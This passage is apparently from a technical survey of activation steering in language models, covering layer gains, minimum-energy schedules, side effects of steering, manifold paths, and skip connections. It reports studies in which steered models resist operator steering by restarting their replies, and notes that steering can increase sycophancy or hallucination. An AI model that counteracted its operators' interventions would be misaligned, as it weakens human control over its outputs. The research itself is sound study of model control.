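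These ratios indicate how the gain is distributed across layers. If a fraction $f$ of the layers shared all the gain equally, uniform steering would need $1/f$ times the minimum energy, so we would expect a ratio of two to five if between a half and a fifth of the layers supplied all the gain. Last-layer steering looks inefficient here mostly because it uses only one layer. If all 36 layers had the same gain, steering at any one of them would need 36 times the minimum, because energy grows with the square of the input. A layer that needs only ten times the minimum supplies a tenth of the total squared gain, which is well above an equal share.

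The comparison also left out two natural alternatives, intervening only at the layer with the highest gain and using a schedule proportional to the measured gains. It shows that spreading an intervention across layers in proportion to gain saves energy, but operators may not need a fitted linear model to do this.

### What a backward pass gives, and what the Gramian adds

An operator can get the gains with less compute from the score's gradients. Backpropagation starts from $\lambda_L = v_L$ and computes the gradient at each earlier layer $k$ as $\lambda_k = A_k^\top\lambda_{k+1}$. The gain at layer $k$ is $g_k = \lambda_k^\top v_k$, so one backward pass per prompt gives all 36 gains without the 32-dimensional approximation.

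Interpretability researchers have used this calculation for years under the name attribution patching. They multiply the gradient by the change in activation to estimate how a model's output would change if one component's activation came from a different prompt. The estimates can be poor. In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects them by adding a term for the curvature of the response. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components caused 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring a few components directly removes much of it.

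These errors matter for steering because a difference-of-means vector is an average of the same kind of change. A gradient that predicts the effect of a push of 0.1 almost perfectly may predict the effect of a full steering vector badly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-8B at each layer in turn and found that next-token probabilities mostly follow an S-shaped curve as the push grows, with more erratic responses in the early layers. The gain is the slope of that curve at zero push. A layer with a low gain can still respond strongly to a larger push if its curve steepens later.

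For a single readout, the Gramian adds nothing to the ranking of layers, since $CWC^\top$ is just the sum of the squared gains. It becomes useful when the operator has several targets at once. Suppose that in the four-layer example a second concept score has gains of 0, 0, 1 and 0.5, and the operator wants to raise the first score by 1 without changing the second. Then

$$CWC^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1.54 & 1.25 \\ 1.25 & 1.25 \end{bmatrix},$$

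where the off-diagonal entry measures how much the two sets of gains overlap. The cheapest inputs are 0.69, 1.72, 0 and 0, with an energy of 3.45. The third layer has the highest gain for the first score, but the plan doesn't use it, because a push there would move the second score just as much. An operator who ranked layers by gain alone would have started with the wrong one.

The Gramian doesn't help with choosing the steering vectors themselves, which the calculation takes as given.

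### Comparing layers whose activations differ in length

Nettasinghe and Joseph give every steering vector length 1, so a unit push counts the same at every layer. But activations can be much longer at some layers than at others. In a model with two billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a typical activation length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so a unit push is much smaller relative to the activations at layer 24.

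Let $n_k$ be the typical length of the activation at layer $k$, and let $w_k = u_k/n_k$ be the push as a share of that length. The score then changes by the sum of $g_k n_k w_k$, so the gain per unit of relative push is $g_k n_k$. If the activations in the four-layer example have lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80, these gains are 2, 10, 40 and 40, and the last layer ties with the third. Steering through the last layer alone then takes 2.1 times the minimum energy, compared with 6.2 times when the operator measures the push in raw units. The advantage that Nettasinghe and Joseph report for spreading steering over many layers could therefore change considerably if the push is measured in a different unit.

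Relative units also have problems. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its pushes to the length of the activation, which made them about 2.5 times as strong at layer 24 as at layer 22. Steering at layer 24 failed because the text became incoherent. A fair unit would measure how much damage a push does, which neither raw nor relative length does reliably.

If GPT-2-large's activations are about as long as those at layer 22, a push of 0.1 in the GPT-2 test was roughly a thousandth of the activation's length. Operators who want to change a model's text use much larger pushes.

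### Where steering works in newer models

Early steering work settled on middle layers after layer sweeps like the one that led Panickssery and colleagues to choose layer 13 of 32. In newer sweeps, the best layer depends heavily on what the operator wants to change.

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered the emotion of generated text in three models that accept text, sound and images. Each change to an activation was at most 12% of the activation's length, and a separate classifier labeled the emotion of the text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, steering did almost nothing in the first six layers or the last three. The best layers were 17 for anger, 18 for joy and 20 for sadness. Averaged over emotions, the best layer was between 48% and 74% of the way through each of the three models.

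The best layer for reading the emotion with a linear probe was seven to ten layers away from the best layer for steering. A probe's accuracy depends on what earlier layers have written into the activation, while the effect of steering depends on what later layers do with it. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe worked best at the last layer, but steering there raised the classifier's probability of joy by only 0.02, the same as a random vector did. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold advantage for steering in the middle layers, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as at the last layer, though with only 30 prompts the confidence interval just includes zero. The evidence for a band of effective layers common to all models is also thin, because steering toward joy at four layers had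 almost no effect in MiniCPM-o-4.5, one of the three models.

Interventions on single facts work best in late layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to raise the probability of a chosen next word, such as "thin", after prompts with a different correct answer, such as "The opposite of hot is". In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the best layers for five kinds of question were 22 to 24. Applying a vector pointing from London to Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", but the same method had no effect at the middle layer.

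*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also found that later interventions had a larger effect. The intervention removed the difference between a model's activations on two wordings of the same question. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the gap in the answer's log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Part of this pattern is expected, because an early correction leaves more layers in which the difference can grow back.

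Intervening at early layers can also work best. *Line of Sight* (2025) added vectors at the positions of image tokens in a vision-language model and found that they worked better at earlier layers. Erasing the image tokens' activations after layer 12 barely harmed the model's replies, so by then the model had already copied the necessary information to other positions.

Gain fully explains the image result, because a push at a position that no later layer reads has a gain of zero. It also fits Billa's result, because a readout of a single next token favours layers close to the output. It only partly explains why middle layers work better for generated text. Nettasinghe and Joseph's gains describe a single pass in which the push affects only the last token, and on some tasks those gains keep rising towards the end of the network, where Wang and colleagues found that steering achieved nothing.

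The difference probably arises because a push in the middle of the network also changes what later tokens receive through attention, so its effect builds up over a reply. A push after the last layer can only shift the next token's probabilities, because no attention follows it. Gains computed with a frozen context omit the effect through attention. An operator could include it by choosing a fixed reply, steering every position in it and taking the gradient of the whole reply's log-probability.

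### Steering at several layers

In the linear model, the effects of pushes at different layers add up exactly. Wang and colleagues steered 12 pairs of layers and found that the joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects in 8 pairs for joy and 7 for anger. For sadness, steering both layers did worse than steering the better layer alone in 6 of the 12 pairs. An S-shaped response could produce the larger joint effects, because two weak pushes together may reach the steep part of the curve. The sadness result suggests that the pushes interfered with each other, which the linear model does not predict when both layers have a positive gain.

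Steering more layers also gives mixed results. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), which converts changes in a model's weights into steering vectors, steering every layer instead of one raised the share of replies showing the target behaviour from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that the layers with the largest separate effects may not work best together. An operator who uses the optimal schedule should therefore check it on the full model at the strength they plan to use, as Nettasinghe and Joseph did for small shifts.

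### Choosing layers

The standard way to choose a layer is still to try them all. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds each steering vector once with a multiplier of 1 and once with $-1$, and finds the layer where this changes the probability of the target behaviour most. This is the same calculation as Nettasinghe and Joseph's measured gain, but with a realistic perturbation and a readout based on the model's answers. The paper then tests nine strengths at the nine layers around that layer, which corrects for nonlinear responses. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so it steers a block of five.

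Several groups have looked for shortcuts for finding the best layer to steer. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an intermediate layer to see which word it would produce. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer where this most often gave the right word was the best or nearly the best for steering in four of the five kinds of question. For geography, it was three layers off, and steering there achieved 0.1% of the possible effect. The logit lens works much like a rough estimate of gain that ignores the layers between the activation and the output, which is reasonable near the end of the network. Across layers, its accuracy correlated with the effect of steering at 0.78, or 0.51 after controlling for depth.

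Billa also measured how strongly the output reacted to small random perturbations at each layer. This sensitivity is close to the trace of a Gramian for perturbations at that layer alone, because both average the response over all directions. Its correlation with the effect of steering was $-0.71$, so a designer who used the trace to choose layers would have tended to pick those where steering worked worst. Depth probably explains some of this correlation, but the result is still a good reason to prefer the gain for a specific readout over general sensitivity.

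In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) score layers using only the activations from which they build the steering vector. For each pair of contrasting examples, they take the difference between the two activations. A layer's score is the total length of the shortest tree of lines connecting all the differences, so a high score means that the differences are widely spread. They tested the method on six personality traits in five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. In one striking case, steering Qwen2.5-3B towards conscientiousness at layers 33 to 35 gave the matching answer a probability of 85%, compared with 52% at layers 21 to 23, which an earlier method called LayerNavigator chose.

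Overall, TopoSteer's advantage is less clear. It beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, but that count uses the better of two versions of the score each time. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. When only one layer was steered in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, a randomly chosen layer came within 0.3 percentage points of TopoSteer's choice, and neither TopoSteer nor LayerNavigator raised the unsteered average by as much as one point. A method that measures the effect of steering at each layer averaged 81.3% across the five models, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long.

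The best layer also differs between prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) measured each prompt's gain as the slope of the desired answer's log-odds against the steering multiplier, over a practical range of $-1.5$ to 1.5. Choosing the best layer for each prompt raised the average slope by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with using one fixed layer. They chose each prompt's layer after trying every layer, so these figures are upper limits. A small network that predicted the best layer from the prompt's text raised the average slope by 19% and 12%, respectively.

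Gains depend on the prompt because Jacobians do, and one backward pass would rank the layers for each new prompt. Gadgil and colleagues instead used a general-purpose text embedding, which contains no information about the steered model's later layers. Comparing the two methods would be a simple test of whether the gain is useful in practice.

Designers can also choose which tokens to steer. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) kept the layer and strength fixed and limited the share of tokens steered. Under that limit, steering the tokens where the model had drifted from the target changed its behaviour more than choosing tokens in other ways. An energy calculation over layers would not capture this advantage because it treats every token alike.

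### Predicting whether steering will succeed

Steering may fail even at the best layer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* produced 1.4 million steered replies from three models with between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. Another language model labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer makes sense). The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased, and averaged only 11% to 23% across all strengths, depending on the model and the type of vector. Concepts such as using emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than broader ones such as asking a clarifying question.

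The linear model can predict the rising half of that curve but not the fall, because it assumes that a stronger push always moves the score further. The width of the successful range varied greatly between concepts, and a gain gives no information about that width either.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering and compared the activations at up to 15 layers after the intervention. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones, using a measure that weights the three outcomes equally. It recognised over-steering best, and its most common error was classifying successes as under-steering. A search that used the classifier to find the right steering strength achieved 98% of the success rate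 of an exhaustive search while generating 11% as many tokens.

The classifier's most useful features measured how closely the steered activation, and the change caused by steering, aligned with the steering vector. The size of the change mattered less. This supports the idea behind layer gain, which also depends on how much of a push remains in the direction of interest. But the classifier uses measurements from the real network, steered at the strength actually used, so it can detect distortions that a Jacobian does not capture. Features from all depths were informative, and no single layer dominated.

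Some failures come from the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two classes were well separated along the vector. When the differences point in dissimilar directions, their average represents few of them well, and a high gain only means that the network responds strongly to a poor vector. This result is compatible with TopoSteer's preference for layers where the differences are spread out, because Braun compared behaviours and TopoSteer compares layers for the same behaviour. Raising a network's gains makes it respond more to whatever vectors operators give it, so the benefit depends on how well the network represents the concepts they want to steer.

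## What low input energy does and does not show

An operator who steers against toxicity wants a less toxic reply that is otherwise as good as before. The steering vector moves an activation and, if it points the right way, the concept score. Even then, the generated text may not change, and the model may lose other abilities. Minimum energy measures only how hard it is to move the activation or the concept score. The third premise of the case for designing with the Gramian, that good steering needs small interventions, assumes that when this takes little energy, the reply will also become less toxic and the model will keep its other abilities.

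Two control inputs with the same energy can have very different effects on behaviour. *How Far Can You Steer?* compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length at 109 steering settings. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, compared with 0.001 for the random vectors.

A shift in multiple-choice answers doesn't guarantee a shift in written replies either. The same study applied settings chosen using multiple-choice questions to open-ended prompts, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour.

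| | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or decrease sycophancy. It could not make the models refuse more, and it increased hallucination whichever way the vector pointed. The operator could not have predicted either failure from a low minimum energy for the concept score.

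### When a short vector does more harm than a long one

When a model processes ordinary text, its activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Suppose the operator adds a vector of length 2 to an activation. In a direction with a standard deviation of 4, this shifts the activation by half a standard deviation, so it stays in the ordinary range. In a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5, it shifts the activation by four standard deviations, into a region where training has done little to shape how later layers respond.

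A designer can allow for this by changing the cost. Ordinary input energy is $u^\top u$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the cost $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u$ counts the push in standard deviations instead of raw units. Another option is to count the push's effect on the model's output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, do this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a small push at one layer,

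$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top G\,u, \qquad G = J^\top H J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from that layer to the final activation, and $H$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the final activation.

Each of these costs has the form $u^\top M u$, up to a constant factor. If $q$ is the gradient of the concept score at the steered layer, the cheapest input that raises the score by $\Delta y$ is

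$$u^* = \frac{M^{-1}q\,\Delta y}{q^\top M^{-1} q}.$$

With ordinary energy, $M = I$ and the operator pushes along $q$. Any other $M$ turns the push towards directions that require less energy under $M$. For steering at several layers, $M$ defines the energy of the whole schedule and $RM^{-1}R^\top$ replaces the Gramian, so the earlier theory still applies.

Take an activation with two coordinates and $q = (1, 2)$, and suppose the operator wants to raise the score by 5. In ordinary text, the first and second coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1. The output is more sensitive to the first coordinate, with $G = \text{diag}(0.06, 0.01)$.

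| Cost that the operator minimises | Best input | Energy | Length in standard deviations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Inverse covariance | (4, 0.5) | 16.25 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| Effect on output | (0.2, 2.4) | 5.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 |

All three inputs raise the score by 5. The inverse-covariance input has over three times the energy of the shortest one but stays closest to normal activations. It also changes the output probabilities about ten times as much. The two alternative measures give different results here because the first coordinate varies more and has more influence.

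Real networks may well be like this. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that output got worse when steered activations were moved sideways, even with their length and concept score held fixed. Shifts along directions in which activations vary a lot did the most damage, and shifts along random directions did the least. An inverse-covariance cost would have been lowest for the most damaging directions.

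Inverse covariance therefore seems more useful for checking whether an activation is still normal than for choosing a direction. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *In-Distribution Steering*. They keep the difference-of-means direction and, for each token, pick the largest multiplier that leaves the activation within the range of 95% of examples of the target behaviour. Averaged over seven datasets, this steered better than a fixed multiplier in all six models they tried.

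The output-based cost function has more direct support. In the *FishBack* experiments, Wang and colleagues changed verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs", and measured how much the probabilities of unrelated words moved. They compared their method with a plain version that pushed along $q$, at settings where both changed the verb form equally. The plain version's median disturbance to unrelated words was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The difference was not significant in the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found a similar advantage for a method that steers at the final layer. These gains are useful but modest, considering that the condition number of $G$ in GPT-2 Small was around ten million. The *FishBack* cost function also covers only the next token, so it doesn't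 measure harm that builds up over a reply.

Comparing networks by input energy can be misleading, because one network can need less energy than another even though steering disturbs its output just as much. Suppose a designer changes the later layers so that every push has twice the effect on the final activation. Then $q$ doubles and $G$ quadruples. In the example, the best input under the output cost shrinks to (0.1, 1.2) and its energy falls from 5.8 to 1.45, but the KL divergence is still 0.03. To make steering safer, the designer would have to increase the effect on the concept score relative to the effect on everything else.

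### Leaving the region of normal activations

A straight push can take an activation outside the normal region even when it starts and ends inside it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, the average activations for the seven answers lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then moved the activation from one day to another, either straight across the ring or along the curve, and recorded the answer probabilities on the way.

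On a ring of radius 1, the straight path between opposite points has length 2 and the path along the ring has length 3.14, but the midpoint of the shorter path is the centre of the ring, far from every day. Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours on the straight path. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also describes predictions on the straight path that were not days at all. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the answer probabilities deviated from normal over the whole path. For weekdays, the deviation was 0.93 for straight paths and 0.34 for curved ones. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), straight paths deviated 2.8 times as far on average.

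Both paths end at the same activation, so the straight one does no harm if the operator steers all the way to that endpoint. The problems arise at intermediate strengths, and an operator using a fixed vector seldom knows how far it will move the activation for a given prompt.

The fitted curve may not be normal between the days either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered the same model at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. Small changes had the least effect near the seven days and much more in the gaps between them. When they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty. The response was smoother when they steered at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had,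 so the two sets of results are compatible.

In an energy calculation, a Jacobian computed at one of the days would therefore underestimate the effect of a push into the gap. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that larger pushes take activations further from the normal region and therefore reduce capability more. That is plausible for different strengths of one vector, but it doesn't justify using length to compare vectors that point in different directions.

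### What steering costs in practice

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It measured how clearly replies expressed a target concept and the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts. A language model scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model.

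| | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A-PSR (trained vectors at all layers) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

In both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had worse side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, which is consistent with the increases in perplexity under Activation-LQR. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to methods that steer a single layer, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all of them in both models. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a narrower study of one steering method, also found that simple prompting gave the best balance.

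Some weak pushes improved abilities unrelated to the concept, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or made those abilities worse. A vector and its reverse have the same energy, so we cannot predict from energy which one will help.

*How Far Can You Steer?* steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, giving 56 cases. In each case, it chose a steering strength that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit set in advance, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. With the 1-point limit, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer at all. The study then tested the settings that did steer on new questions, where they passed if they changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit again. The pass rate was 37.5% at 1 point, 72.7% at 3 and 76.8% at 5. Sampling error probably explains part of the low pass rate at 1 point.

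Staying within the limit on those benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. At the 3-point settings, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The rise in perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the length of the push relative to the activation. This is good evidence that, among difference-of-means vectors, smaller pushes do less damage to ordinary text prediction, which is a limited form of the third premise. The study also notes that the same technique can increase sycophancy or hallucination, so making a network easy to steer also helps people who want to use it for harm.

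Other damage comes from specific parts of the steering vector. Each attention score measures how well the current token's query vector matches the key vector of a token in the context. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies steering that adds a vector $r$ to the queries. This shifts attention between two tokens, with keys $k_a$ and $k_b$, according to $r^\top(k_a - k_b)$. On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering drew attention away from those few tokens.

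Luo and colleagues removed the parts of $r$ that most strongly shifted attention between important and unimportant tokens. This cut the loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. Trying to remove every effect on attention preserved other abilities but largely stopped the steering from working. A designer could account for these side effects in an energy calculation by making $M$ large in the harmful directions. The result applies only to steering through queries, because steering the residual stream also changes keys and everything else the layer computes.

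### Controllability estimated from generated text

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues estimate controllability from a model's output, without needing information about its layers. Their framework allows any kind of input, including steering vectors, but their experiments used prompts. They divide the readout into $N$ bins, such as ten levels of formality. A bin is reachable from an opening prompt if randomly sampled inputs produce an output in that bin with probability at least $p$. A bin is $\alpha$-controllable if it is reachable from at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of opening prompts.

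To find every reachable bin from one opening with probability at least $1-\delta$, they need

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

sampled dialogues. They repeat this for $k$ openings and keep only the bins that turned up every time. A second bound gives the $k$ that makes it unlikely for many uncontrollable bins to survive. With ten bins, $p = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% error allowance and 95% overall confidence, 64 openings with 198 dialogues each are enough, or about 12,700 dialogues in total. The guarantee holds however nonlinear the model is, but only for the chosen readout and the chosen distributions of openings and inputs.

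This procedure guards against calling a bin controllable when it isn't, but it is less reliable at recognizing bins that are controllable. Suppose 95% of openings can reach a bin and the rest never do. The bin is controllable by the definition with $\alpha = 0.1$, but all 64 openings would reach it only about 4% of the time. The estimate can therefore make a model look less controllable than it is.

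Cheng and colleagues conclude that models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks", though their results vary a lot. When the user asked for a level of formality without giving examples, none of three small language models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Replies often overshot the target, even though the user's feedback stated both the requested level and the level produced. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale, but the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random levels. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers and strings of a given length. Image generators did badly at placing an object where the user asked. Control by prompt depends heavily on the task, and results from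 these small models are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

The results could hold even if internal states are easy to move. An operator who adds vectors can put an activation almost anywhere, while a user can only produce activations that result from some text. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a finding by Mishra and colleagues that steering moves the residual stream to points that almost surely no prompt produces. The targets also differ, since *GenCtrl* scores whole replies and a minimum-energy calculation covers a single forward pass. Running the *GenCtrl* procedure with steering vectors as inputs would show how much of the difference comes from prompting.

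### Recovery during generation

A change that takes little energy in one pass may not last through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. At every generated token, they added a vector for an unrelated topic, such as body positions, to the model's activations. They took these vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can often interpret.

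In 7.4% of 4,877 trials, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. Its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all trials, even though the steering vector was still active. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of trials. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because stronger steering made the text repetitive. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, successful recoveries rose to 14.8%.

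The restarts seem to be mostly a reaction to the text already written. An unsteered model given an off-topic beginning corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model. On-topic text also helps the model stay on topic, but that explains only about half the improvement after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features associated with self-correction, and setting them to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

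These rates count only explicit restarts, so they miss cases where the model recovers without saying so. They also come from vectors unrelated to the request, and models may respond differently to vectors that make a relevant answer safer or more polite. Even so, the generated text gives the model a feedback path that a single-pass Gramian leaves out, and this feedback can counteract the operator's steering.

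### Models that adjust their own activations

Some models can change their own activations on request, which is different from being easy for an operator to steer. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested 25 models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model had to copy a sentence exactly while following an instruction about a concept, such as to think about bread. The researchers measured how far the activations moved along the direction for that concept.

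A score from 0 to 1 combined six measures of how well a model could control a concept: raising it, suppressing it, setting its intensity, sustaining it across different kinds of word, confining it to part of the sentence, and confining it to one layer. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and did not follow model size. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest. Nearly all the models could raise or lower a concept's intensity on a four-step scale, but none could confine the change to a layer named in the prompt.

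Kowalski and colleagues counted only trials in which the model copied the sentence almost perfectly, so the visible behaviour stayed the same while the concept score rose. The operator added no vector in these tests. The score rose because the network responded to an instruction. A high score therefore reflects how well a model follows such instructions, and is not evidence that an added vector would need little energy.

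## Skip connections, normalization and parallel streams

The fourth premise is that a designer can make a network easier to steer by changing its architecture or training, with acceptable tradeoffs. The residual stream is a natural place to start because it carries a push from the layer where the operator adds it to the end of the network. Designers have often modified the stream, usually to make training more stable, and their results matter for steering because training and steering depend on the same products of Jacobians.

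### Gradients and pushes cross the same layers

As before, $\Phi$ is the product of the later layers' Jacobians. A push $u$ at layer $k$ changes the final activation by $\Phi u$, and backpropagation turns the training loss's gradient $g$ at the final activation into $\Phi^\top g$ at layer $k$. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that $\Phi$ therefore sets the size of early layers' updates. $\Phi$ and $\Phi^\top$ have the same singular values, so early pushes fade if gradients vanish in every direction, and some pushes grow enormously if some gradients explode.

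Making a network easier to train doesn't always make it easier to steer. Training requires that the gradient of the loss not vanish, but an operator needs the same of the gradient of a concept score, which can point in a different direction.

The simplest model of a stream is a single number that every layer multiplies by $a$:

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k).$$

Over 32 layers, the Gramian is $W = 1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{62}$, and shifting the final value by 1 takes an energy of $1/W$.

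| $a$ | Energy, pushing at all 32 layers | Energy, pushing at the first layer only | Final size of a unit push at the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 687 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.0047 | 0.049 | 4.5 |

The network with $a = 1.05$ needs the least energy to shift the final activation by 1. But its layers also multiply everything else in the stream, so the activation grows about 4.5 times after the first push. The operator therefore has to shift it by 4.5 to change it by the same proportion as a shift of 1 does when $a = 1$. This takes an energy of 0.097, about three times as much as in the network with $a = 1$.

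If the operator also measures each push relative to the activation's size at that layer, the energy is 0.031 for every value of $a$, because dividing the state and the pushes by the stream's growth removes $a$ from the equation. A designer who minimised raw energy would therefore favour networks whose streams grow quickly, even though that growth doesn't help the operator. The operator benefits when layers preserve the steered direction relative to the rest of the stream.

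### Skip strength and the collapse of token differences

A skip connection is the part of a layer that carries the old activation forward. If $G$ is the Jacobian of what the layer adds, the whole layer has the Jacobian $I + G$, instead of the $G$ it would have without the skip connection. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that multiply the old activation by an adjustable strength $\lambda$, which makes the Jacobian $\lambda I + G$. Ordinary transformers have $\lambda = 1$. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe $\lambda$ as a control gain that the designer sets once and that doesn't respond to the activation.

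Without skip connections, attention tends to make all the tokens' activations alike, which researchers call rank collapse. Suppose attention replaces each of two tokens' vectors with 75% of its own and 25% of the other's. The difference between them halves at every layer, so after ten layers it shrinks to about a thousandth. If a skip connection adds $\lambda$ times each layer's input to its output, each layer multiplies the difference by $\lambda + 0.5$ and the average of the two vectors by $\lambda + 1$. Relative to the average, the difference then shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per layer at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.9 at $\lambda = 4$. At $\lambda = -3$ it grows by a factor of 1.25.

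Rank collapse would make it hard to steer one token differently from another. The operator has to change the difference between their activations, and if the layers shrink that difference, an intervention at an early layer can change only what their activations have in common.

Arangath Joseph and colleagues measure the spread of the tokens as $\mu^2 = \sum_t \|y_t - \bar y\|^2$, where $y_t$ is the activation of token $t$ and $\bar y$ is the average over tokens. They prove that after $K$ layers $\mu^2$ is at least $\rho^K$ times its starting value if

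$$\lambda^2 > \rho\,(SC + |\lambda|)^2.$$

Here $C$ bounds the size of the matrix of attention weights, and $S$ bounds the size of the matrices that transform the tokens before attention averages them. The theorem assumes normalization after each layer, no multilayer perceptrons, and tokens that start far enough apart. No $\lambda$ satisfies the condition with $\rho = 1$, so the theorem always allows some collapse, but a large enough $\lambda$ makes the fastest collapse it allows as slow as the designer likes.

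The theorem requires impractically large values of $\lambda$. For 128 tokens, $C$ is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3. Even under the favorable assumption that $S = 1$, $\lambda$ must exceed 209 to guarantee that each layer keeps 90% of $\mu^2$. At the usual $\lambda = 1$, the theorem guarantees only that each layer keeps about 0.7%.

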